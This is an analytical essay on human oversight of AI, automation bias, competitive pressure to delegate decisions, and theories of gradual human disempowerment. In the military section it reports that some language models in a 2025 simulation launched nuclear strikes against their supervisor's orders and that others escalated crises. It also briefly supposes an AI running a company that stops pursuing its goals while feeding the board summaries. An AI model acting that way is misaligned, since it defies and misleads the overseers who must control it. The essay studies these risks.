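*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how good advice can make decisions worse. It divides the effect of advice into the value of what the machine adds to the person's knowledge and the harm done when the person misuses the advice. The misuse it studies is *correlation neglect*, treating the machine's advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on facts the person has already considered.

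Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A positive blood test is four times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, so a positive result raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. An AI that has read the same test then tells the doctor that the result points to the disease. If the doctor treats the AI's opinion as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the estimate rises to 80%, even though the AI added no information.

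In the model, whether the person, the machine or the two together decide best depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the machine's. With little overlap, a person advised by the machine does better than either alone until the machine becomes very good. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, a stronger one makes the pair better than either alone, and a very strong one does best by itself. With high overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and the machine replaces the person once it is good enough.

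All three paths end in automation only because Amin and colleagues assume that the machine improves while people's use of it does not. More evidence would never worsen the decisions of a person who combined it perfectly. One of the main questions about human checks is therefore how well reviewers can learn to use advice, and the evidence on how they use it now is not encouraging.

### Why reviewers let errors through

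*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

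Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people override both right and wrong answers from an AI. They were studying *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. A person who does this stops reasoning about the problem at all, unlike someone who uses a calculator for one step.

Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

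In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Reviewers who overrode answers at these rates could improve only a machine that was right less than about 73% of the time, even if every override of a wrong answer produced the right one. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

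A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy, but it didn't reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. When people got small payments for right answers and immediate feedback, they overrode 42.3% of the machine's wrong answers instead of 20.0%, and 7.8% of its right ones instead of 12.4%. On these figures, they could improve on a machine that was up to about 84% accurate, compared with about 62% before. Few reviewers at work get such prompt feedback, and a bail judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

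The puzzles were designed to mislead, little was at stake, and nobody had a professional duty to catch the errors. Shaw and Nave also note that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Someone who accepts every answer from a machine that is right 99% of the time will make few mistakes, but won't catch any of the machine's errors.

Reviewing AI agents is harder, because an agent can delete files or move money before it gives a final answer. Many agents therefore ask for permission as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which users click through one request after another and stop paying close attention. Agents also generate plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers take shortcuts. Experienced programmers assume, for example, that an agent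 will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper that relies partly on users' accounts of their own experience. But arithmetic suggests why a reviewer's attention would fade. Someone who reviews 50 decisions a day from a machine that is right 99% of the time will see one error every two days on average. Long use of the machine may also weaken the skills needed to recognise errors.

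Speed also weakens the human check. Wiener feared that human criticism would come too late, and military targeting is now an example. The Straits Times describes systems that cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. A commander who formally approves each strike may have no time to examine any of them.

Training can help. Airlines teach pilots how their automation works and how it can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand sometimes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points and rotating reviewers before they tire. Machine explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in *AutoAnalysis* they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Those larger gains could have come from people spotting errors better or from following a stronger machine more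 often.

### Separate judgments and separate tasks

People also reject good advice, especially when they have already made up their minds. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrests. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted people, those who were wrong accepted the correction only 34% of the time, while those who were right rejected the bad advice 80% of the time.

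Good corrections were more common than bad ones (21% of all cases against 13%). On these averages, people who kept the final say avoided about 10 of the machine's errors in every 100 cases but rejected about 14 of its right answers. They trusted the machine too little, while Shaw and Nave's participants trusted it too much, perhaps because they could ask for an answer before working one out. Both groups were poor at telling which advice to follow, so simply encouraging more trust or more suspicion wouldn't solve the problem.

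Berger and colleagues propose *independent aggregation*, in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This way, nobody is asked to judge the machine's advice. The researchers used existing data from more than 41,000 human decisions to calculate how the procedure would have performed. In all ten datasets, it would have been more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

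The procedure overturns the machine only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If each person is right 80% of the time and everyone's errors are unrelated, both people catch a machine error 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrongly reject a right answer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). These are *h* and *f* in the override inequality. If the machine alone is right 90% of the time, the procedure raises accuracy to 92.8%. The benefit disappears once the machine's accuracy reaches about 94%, and at 99% the procedure lowers accuracy to about 96%.

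In practice, errors are related, because some cases are hard for everybody. In the data, the second person sided with the machine 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. In every 100 cases, this corrects about six decisions and spoils about six, which would make the procedure about as accurate as the machine alone. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Combining independent judgments is a better way to use human judgment than showing people the machine's answer first, but it doesn't let people keep improving on the machine's decisions as the machine gets better.

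*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then settled on a final answer. People and AI together did better than either did alone. In 5.5% of cases, the teams found the right answer through discussion even though neither the people nor the agents had it at first, which a vote among the initial answers could not have done. The teams' error rate also fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds, which is some evidence that people's use of AI can change.

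But these players were not checking a superior machine. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the organisers wrote questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. Human help is most valuable under these conditions, which may become rarer as AI improves.

People and machines can also handle different parts of a decision. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had enough studies to find that dividing the work was associated with better results in both augmentation and synergy. They caution that this is an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and that only controlled tests could show whether the division caused the improvement.

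In a bail case, a sensible division would have the machine predict the risk and the court decide how much weight to give the harm of a needless detention. The judge could still add facts missing from the record but would have no reason to second-guess the risk score on a hunch. People would then decide the part that can't be settled from records of past cases, but they would give up the final say over the prediction, which leaves them a smaller role than they have in the usual reply to the argument.

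### Accountability and the power to stop

There are reasons other than accuracy to keep a human reviewer. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility. A defendant can also ask a judge for reasons and challenge them on appeal. A court might reasonably accept a few more errors to preserve this accountability, just as it accepts the expense of hearings.

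However, holding a reviewer responsible for a mistake is fair only if the reviewer could have prevented it. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name *moral crumple zone* to the position of a person who "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a reviewer who approves hundreds of decisions a day can absorb the blame for a system that others designed, which protects the operator that set the pace.

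Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures the public without describing anything the human does. They draw on Ben Green, who studied government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that they let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. On this view, an ineffective check is worse than none, because people who would otherwise object to the system believe somebody is watching it.

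Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the law classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

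These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Wilson and colleagues consider the legal meaning of effective oversight still unclear. Unlike many policies, the list of abilities directly addresses automation bias. But a reviewer could have every ability listed and still worsen more decisions than they improved. To check for this, an operator would have to record the overrides and compare them with what the machine would have done.

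A person can also supervise a system without reviewing each decision, by watching its overall record and switching it off if the record worsens. The trivia tournaments included a small test of this, in which agents could answer some questions without consulting their teammates, but a team could mute an agent that kept making mistakes. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Their main mistake was waiting too long, and 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have.

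The power to stop a system can be valuable even when nobody can improve its individual decisions. Suppose a recession reduces a lending program's accuracy from 99% to 90%. An auditor who establishes the right answer in 500 past cases would expect to find about five errors at 99% accuracy and about 50 at 90%. The auditor would easily see that difference, but a loan officer approving one application at a time might miss it. The right answer is difficult to establish for applicants the program refused, however. The bank must also be able to lend without the program until someone repairs it, which may be hard if the bank no longer employs loan officers.

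## Why delegation would spread from some decisions to most

The argument's second claim is that people will give AI systems most of the decisions in which competence matters. Their reasons for doing so matter because the decisions can be hard to take back, as when a bank no longer has loan officers. A bank has an obvious reason to hand over one kind of decision if a program makes it better than people do. But the claim requires a reason for banks, hospitals, ministries and armies to continue until they have handed over most of their decisions, including some that the people involved would rather keep.

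### Quality, cost and speed

People may delegate a decision to a machine because it decides better, costs less or is faster. These reasons often coincide, but each applies to a different range of decisions.

Suppose a loan officer costs the bank £40 per application and a program costs 4p. Even if the program's decisions earn £30 less per application than the officer's, the bank comes out £9.96 ahead, because it saves £39.96. Cost can therefore lead to delegation even where the machine decides worse than the person it replaces, so the second claim doesn't depend entirely on the first. The saving matters much less for a £10 million loan to a company, where a slightly worse decision could lose thousands. Delegation to save money should therefore reach small, frequent decisions before large, rare ones.

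If applicants take the first offer they get, a bank that answers in two days will lose them to one that answers in two seconds, however good its officers are. Competition on quality or cost leaves room for a person to check doubtful cases, but competition on speed often doesn't, because the check causes the delay.

Delegation may also make further delegation more attractive. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a public institution that comes to see human deliberation as a bottleneck and bypasses it. The institution then loses some of the expertise that deliberation requires, which makes bypassing it more tempting the next time. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure for contesting decisions. The simulation illustrates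 how this loop could work, but its timelines follow from equations Sahoo chose rather than observations of real institutions, so they don't show how long the process would take.

### A game between two firms

Competition can lead a firm to delegate even if its managers would prefer not to. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer company whose head has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to replace anyone. Then a competitor brings in robots and AI agents. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, whoever makes it, so the company must do the same or go out of business.

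The reasoning can be made exact with a simple game in which two firms each choose whether to keep human decision-makers or delegate to AI. The table gives their yearly profits in millions, with the first firm's profit listed first.

| | Second firm keeps human deciders | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps human deciders | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| First firm delegates | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

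If the second firm keeps its human decision-makers, the first earns 14 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If the second firm delegates, the first earns 8 by delegating and 4 by not delegating. The first firm earns more by delegating in both cases, and the same is true for the second. Both therefore delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

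In these figures, delegating always adds 4 to a firm's own profit and takes 6 from its rival's. Each firm ignores the 6 because the loss falls on its rival. The result changes if delegating also costs the firm itself more than 4, which could happen in several ways.

One is liability. Suppose delegation brings a yearly risk of 1 in 50 of an accident that does 250 of damage to outsiders, so the expected cost is 5 a year. If the courts make the firm pay in full, delegating lowers its profit by 1 on average, and both firms keep their human deciders. But a firm with only 100 in assets can't pay more than 100, so its expected cost falls to 2 and delegating is profitable again.

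Customers could also change the result if they paid enough extra for human decisions to raise the profit of a firm that keeps human decision-makers by more than 4. Some patients or private banking clients might do this, but buyers of hammers probably wouldn't. Sometimes the delegating firm bears the losses even if no court or customer penalizes it. A trading firm loses its own money when its program makes bad trades, so it has reason to be careful about what it delegates.

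A regulation that banned both firms from delegating would raise each one's profit from 8 to 10, so both would have reason to support it. They would have much less reason to support it if a foreign competitor could ignore the ban and take their customers.

Firms also compete year after year. Suppose each of two firms keeps its human decision-makers for as long as the other does, and delegates permanently if the other ever delegates. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 4 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Breaking it doesn't pay if the firm values next year's profit at least two thirds as much as this year's. Such restraint is harder to maintain among many firms, and it fails if the first firm to delegate can drive the others out of business.

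The game's result depends on its assumed payoffs. If AI were good enough to earn each firm 12 when both delegated, neither would regret it. The game also counts only the firms' profits. If those fall because competition has lowered prices, customers may gain more than the firms lose. To show that people in general lose when everyone delegates, a defender of the argument has to identify some loss other than lower profits.

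### What institutions need people for

The best-known attempt to explain this spread dates from January 2025, when Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four other researchers introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". A later version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that large institutions serve people's interests partly because people control them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without people. AI that replaces human work and thought could remove the second reason and weaken the first.

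Firms need workers, who can strike or leave and who spend their wages on things they want. People also decide where to invest. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and bargaining power. If AI also makes the purchasing and investment decisions, more of what the economy produces may go to other automated firms, and less to things people chose.

Culture has depended on people to create ideas, stories and customs and pass them on, so beliefs that ruined the people who held them would tend to die out. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company, could spread ideas even if those ideas ruin the people who adopt them. They could also learn to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, because content that does so holds attention.

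Kulveit told CBS News that states have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers. They have also needed them as officials, and a government that relies on so many people has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. A government with automated police, soldiers and administrators, and with tax revenue from automated firms, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit compares such governments to those of oil states, which tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their citizens for revenue. The comparison doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

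These effects could reinforce one another. Wealthy automated firms could fund political campaigns and media. A state that needed its citizens less would have less reason to tax those firms on the citizens' behalf, and people who saw AI decisions as normal would be less likely to oppose either development. Kulveit has compared some answers to this problem to a shell game. People who hear that wages may disappear say that the state will redistribute income, and when they hear that the state may stop responding to its citizens, they rely on some other institution to correct it. He argues that each remedy depends on a working institution that the same process may be weakening.

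All of this could happen without an AI that wants power or a person who plans the result, but only if AI can replace people in nearly all of these roles, including as decision-makers.

### Would people still own the machines?

A common criticism of the theory of gradual disempowerment is that people would keep their power because they would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained.

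Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 1,000 and cuts wages to zero, so owners receive all 1,000. People as a whole still receive everything and are ten times richer, but anyone who lived on wages alone now has nothing. The essay accepts this consequence and concludes that economic power would stay with people but become highly concentrated among them.

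People on Kulveit and colleagues' side of the debate doubt that today's owners would keep their share. Governments don't always respect property rights. Owning a broad fund of existing companies also may not be enough when the economy is changing radically, because much of the new wealth may arise outside those companies. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that landed aristocrats could see industrialisation happening but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. But the aristocrats lost their position to other people, so their example supports the prediction of concentrated power better than the prediction that everyone will lose power.

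Another co-author replied to critics that owners already often don't know what their property is doing. He said he had very little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing. His critic answered that companies still mostly serve their shareholders' interests, and that shareholders of AI-run companies could keep collecting and spending the profits. Whether such shareholders would still have control, or only an income, depends on what counts as control.

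The same essay argues that the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies are unlikely to let themselves lose control. There are perhaps a few dozen of them, and if their AI systems told them the truth, they would know what was coming. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, as in the repeated game between firms. The reply is that knowing about a problem doesn't give anyone the power to solve it. A chief executive can shut down a harmful department but can't stop competitors from doing the same harm. Even a truthful and obedient AI might report that it could build a successor that would beat the rival's system and have a 90% chance of remaining obedient. A leader who feared losing might well accept the 10% risk of disobedience.

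*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also develops the opposing case. With about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries, hundreds of people would have to agree. Each country might refuse to let a foreign AI inspect its system closely enough to confirm that the system would keep a promise. Many users might prefer AI systems that flattered them to ones that warned them. The essay describes this scenario as coherent but much less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

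Much of the disagreement is about what *aligned* means. According to the essay, the most convincing versions of the theory either require AI that is not properly aligned or end in concentrated power. Kulveit's side replies that this is true only if alignment means something very ambitious, such as serving what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. An AI that does what its developer wants and approves of is aligned in the usual sense, and competition between developers could still lead to a result that none of them wanted.

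These critics mostly accept that delegation will spread. The essay predicts that people will eventually do almost none of the work or decision-making, and considers this good if AI is well aligned. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to a better decision maker could be a grave mistake. On this view, a hospital that kept human diagnosticians after machines had clearly surpassed them would be letting patients die to preserve a human role. This is a serious case for delegation, and it challenges the later claim that the outcome would be bad.

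The essay also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with the help of AI. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but how much the time helps depends on whether people keep the skills and authority to respond, which Sahoo expects repeated delegation to erode.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, challenges the second claim more directly in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces disempowerment but none that would slow or reverse it, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. Jedlička borrows from the historian Alex Roland the image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to go through.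 If enough people expect AI to take their jobs or their votes, they may cause political upheaval long before it could do either, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, and this is a good reason to treat gradual disempowerment as one possible future among several. But opposition can stop delegation only if it changes the incentives to delegate, and conflict can also strengthen those incentives. Jedlička's history of weapons includes the Manhattan Project, whose success led governments to spend heavily on military science.

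Another criticism, made in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the theory depends on institutions now serving people well enough for their errors to be corrected. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose to AI, but also weaker means of preventing the loss.

### Speed in military command

The pressure to decide quickly is greatest in military command, because an opponent can shorten the time available. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in place for 15 minutes after firing. If finding it takes two minutes and a missile takes eight minutes to reach it, a commander has five minutes to decide. If the enemy learns to move the launcher after 11 minutes, the commander has one. An officer who needs three minutes to decide will then miss every launcher, however careful the decision.

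The commander's country can't relieve this pressure by slowing down. CBS News points out that if the United States used AI to make decisions in battle, its enemies would face pressure to do the same. When one side delegates decisions to AI, the other has less time for human judgment, just as each firm's delegation reduced the other's profit.

Armed forces already plan to make decisions faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the US military's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Under the strategy, AI would organise and analyse incoming information with increasing speed and autonomy so that commanders can decide sooner. Its priorities include integrating the communications used to command nuclear forces. Contractors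 also sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps of an attack.

These plans are stronger evidence of pressure to delegate than of armies having done so. The strategy aims to speed up commanders' decisions, but commanders still formally make them. The programme may be less advanced than its name suggests. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Defense Department develop a framework to guide the programme's investments and measure its progress.

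Fast decisions can also be bad ones. Fujimoto and Benz report a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now out of date, and simulated crises differ from real ones, but the results are a reason to doubt that an army that delegates decisions to make them faster will also make them better.

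An army that started a war by mistake would suffer from it, which should encourage caution, just as a delegating firm's own losses do in the game. But the fear of losing a war in minutes may be stronger. The two sides could agree to keep humans making the decisions, but each would want proof that the other was doing so. Nuclear treaties have relied on physical checks. When a treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test for AI. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and its owner could switch between the two with new software.

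### How far delegation has gone

Most figures on the spread of AI measure use rather than delegation. A firm uses AI if an employee asks a chatbot to draft a letter, but the employee still decides what to send. The firm delegates a decision only when the system's output settles it without a person choosing, as when a program refuses a loan or an AI agent places an order.

In the Census Bureau's survey, most US firms still don't report using AI. But the survey counts a small shop and a multinational as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of the share of economic activity that AI affects.

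Large companies have gone further, and many are testing or deploying AI agents. Agents can carry out decisions as well as recommend them, so adopting them comes closer to delegation. But a company can use agents widely and still require a person to approve every purchase.

In surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey, only a minority of companies report that AI has affected their earnings. If delegating gave firms the advantage it does in the game, one might expect more companies to report an effect. Perhaps companies are using agents mainly for work that makes little difference to profits, or are paying the costs before the benefits arrive. Competition may also have forced them to pass the gains on to customers, as it might when both firms delegate. The surveys can't show which of these explanations is right, and they don't clearly support the idea that firms must delegate now or fail.

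AI companies have probably delegated more decisions to AI than most organisations. Staff at Anthropic, for example, use the company's own model, Claude, heavily for writing code. A system that writes a program makes many small choices, though people can still decide what to build and whether to use the result. An AI company is about the most favourable place for delegation, because its staff know the systems well and much of its work is software, which is relatively easy to test.

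None of this evidence measures the share of consequential decisions that AI systems make. It suggests that use is common in large companies and that some AI companies rely on their own systems for much of their programming. It does not show that most organisations let AI systems choose their goals, budgets or senior staff. The second claim remains a forecast, and it is more plausible for frequent decisions with measurable results than for choices of this kind.

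### Resistance to delegation

People don't always want a better decision maker. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as business students' performance, using data from the students' applications. Participants then chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model forecast and err were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People seem to forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's. Berger's participants were similarly reluctant to accept an AI's corrections.

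In other experiments, reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Aversion to algorithms is therefore not a general human trait that will stop delegation everywhere. It may be strongest among professionals, who stand to lose the most authority, and among people who have just seen a machine fail.

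People's reluctance to delegate also matters less when somebody else makes the choice. The loan officer may distrust the program, but the bank decides whether to install it, and a bank that gives in to its officers' distrust may lose business to one that doesn't. Competition is also a problem for a proposal by Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the study of approval fatigue, to build "strategic friction" into AI systems by requiring people to take part at set points. The delay would put a firm at a disadvantage unless an industry-wide rule slowed its rivals too. Unions, professions and voters who can obtain such a rule are a stronger obstacle to delegation than individuals who dislike algorithms.

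Aversion can also be easy to overcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. An organisation might therefore get its staff to accept a machine that mostly determined each decision by letting them make small changes.

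## What it is to be in control, and when delegation gives it up

The argument's fourth claim is that if AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future. This means actual control, which people can lack even when they feel in control. Staff who can make small adjustments to a machine's forecasts, for example, may feel in control of decisions that the machine mostly determines. But making fewer decisions doesn't always mean losing control. The owner of a restaurant may leave the menu, the hiring and the accounts to a manager and still be in charge. To test the claim, we have to say what power the owner keeps and what could take it away.

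### Setting goals and achieving them

Writers on AI usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The result must also depend on what one does. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, and an honest lottery winner didn't control the draw.

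The definition comes with four requirements. Suppose a bank wants no more than 3% of its borrowers to default.

1. The bank must be able to set goals and reset them. If a recession puts 3% out of reach, the managers need to be able to choose 5% instead.
2. It needs a working control loop, which means that it observes what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then observes again. A bank that learns of missed payments a year late has a broken loop.
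3. It needs enough capacity to respond to whatever upsets its plans. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics, called this *requisite variety*. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
4. Its parts must pursue goals that serve its own. A sales team that earns a commission on every loan will work against the target.

A good lending program could help meet at least the second and third requirements by spotting missed payments sooner and adjusting thousands of decisions overnight. Delegation can therefore increase control in this sense, so the fourth claim can't be true of all delegation.

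The definition also separates people's loss of control from a machine's gain of it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which might become unable to settle cases even though no AI system was running them. People could also keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every machine involved.

One weakness of the definition is that people can satisfy it by wanting less. Chin and colleagues count a job applicant who gives up and decides to claim unemployment benefit as resetting a goal, and resetting goals is often sensible. But a population that had learned to want only what its machines provided would achieve all its goals. Chin and colleagues treat some influences on people's goals as a loss of control, such as recommendation systems that radicalise users, but the definition alone gives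 no way to distinguish these from ordinary persuasion.

### Losing control at one level and keeping it at another

Goals form a hierarchy. Chin and colleagues put operational decisions, which are routine and easy to check, at the bottom. These carry out tactical decisions, which sit below strategic ones. Ideals, such as an organisation's mission, are at the top. People can lose control at a lower level and still keep it at a higher one.

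In one of their examples, a delivery company sets routes and pays drivers a bonus for meeting targets, but it doesn't steer the trucks. If each of 1,000 drivers makes 500 choices a day about speed, lanes and parking, and the managers make 50 between them, the drivers make 99.99% of the company's decisions. The managers still control deliveries, because the drivers' choices serve a goal that the managers set and can change. The managers would still be in control if self-driving trucks replaced every driver.

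The fourth claim therefore depends on which decisions are handed over, not just how many. Suppose the company goes on to let AI systems set its schedules, then choose which towns to serve, and finally decide whether to stay in the delivery business. After each step people set fewer and more general goals, and after the last they set none. The claim is true almost by definition if AI systems make the decisions at every level and nobody can overrule them, but it is false if they make only the lowest-level decisions.

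The difficult cases arise when people keep the top level and machines run the rest. The people at the top then depend on the levels below for information. A board that reads only summaries written by the system that runs the company could keep setting goals for years without learning that the system had stopped pursuing them. The board would still meet the first of the four requirements, but its control loop would have failed.

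Control also depends on whose goals we consider. The delivery company may have full control of its parcels while a driver has lost control of his working day.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Some defenders of delegation expect people to keep owning companies that AI systems run, and to live on the profits. Such shareholders could achieve many personal goals but might have no say in what the companies did. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment that help describe these shareholders' situation.

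*Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach decides who trains, how, and in which position, but this power is legitimate because the players consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity as a whole losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

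The shareholders might be comfortable, without anyone giving them orders. But if everyone were in their position, humanity would be disenfranchised. The loss of control of the future predicted in the fourth claim is of this kind, and it could happen without anyone going hungry.

Humanity is disenfranchised in this sense only if no human process plays a central role, and Bales counts even a single dictator's whims as a human process. If ten executives directed all the world's AI systems, humanity would not be disenfranchised, although nearly everyone would have lost their say. Anyone who defends the fourth claim has to specify whether they predict disenfranchisement or control by a few people.

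Bales also points out that people don't necessarily lose power when machines gain it. Power over someone always leaves that person subject to it, but the power to do things can grow without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients can do more too. For very capable AI systems to leave people with less power, something further would have to happen, such as the systems taking land and money that people need, or using their abilities to direct people or reshape the world. Even a system that wanted human labour might find it safer to pay for it than to use force, since force invites retaliation.

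Bales mainly discusses AI systems that seek power for their own goals and don't care about people. The fourth claim also covers systems that do as they are told. For those systems, the missing step would have to come from how institutions make decisions.

### A board with machines on it

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this step using *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They work at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that advises on public policy, and wanted a way to track the piecemeal loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had described.

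A *decisive coalition* is a set of decision makers who together can settle a matter whatever the others want. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose a nine-seat board decides by five votes. Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. AI systems then take over seats one at a time and always vote together. The middle column of the table counts the minimal coalitions that consist only of people. The last column gives the chance that the systems are on the winning side if every person is equally likely to vote with or against them.

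| Seats held by AI systems | Minimal coalitions made up only of people | Chance that the systems win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | – |
| 1 | 56 | 64% |
| 2 | 21 | 77% |
| 3 | 6 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% |

With four systems on the board, people still hold a majority of the seats, but they can defeat the systems only by voting unanimously. The systems need only one of the five people to vote with them. If the people voted at random, the systems would win 31 times out of 32, so the number of seats people hold overstates their control. With a fifth seat, the systems can decide everything alone. The other four members may still attend, speak and vote, but they can't change the result.

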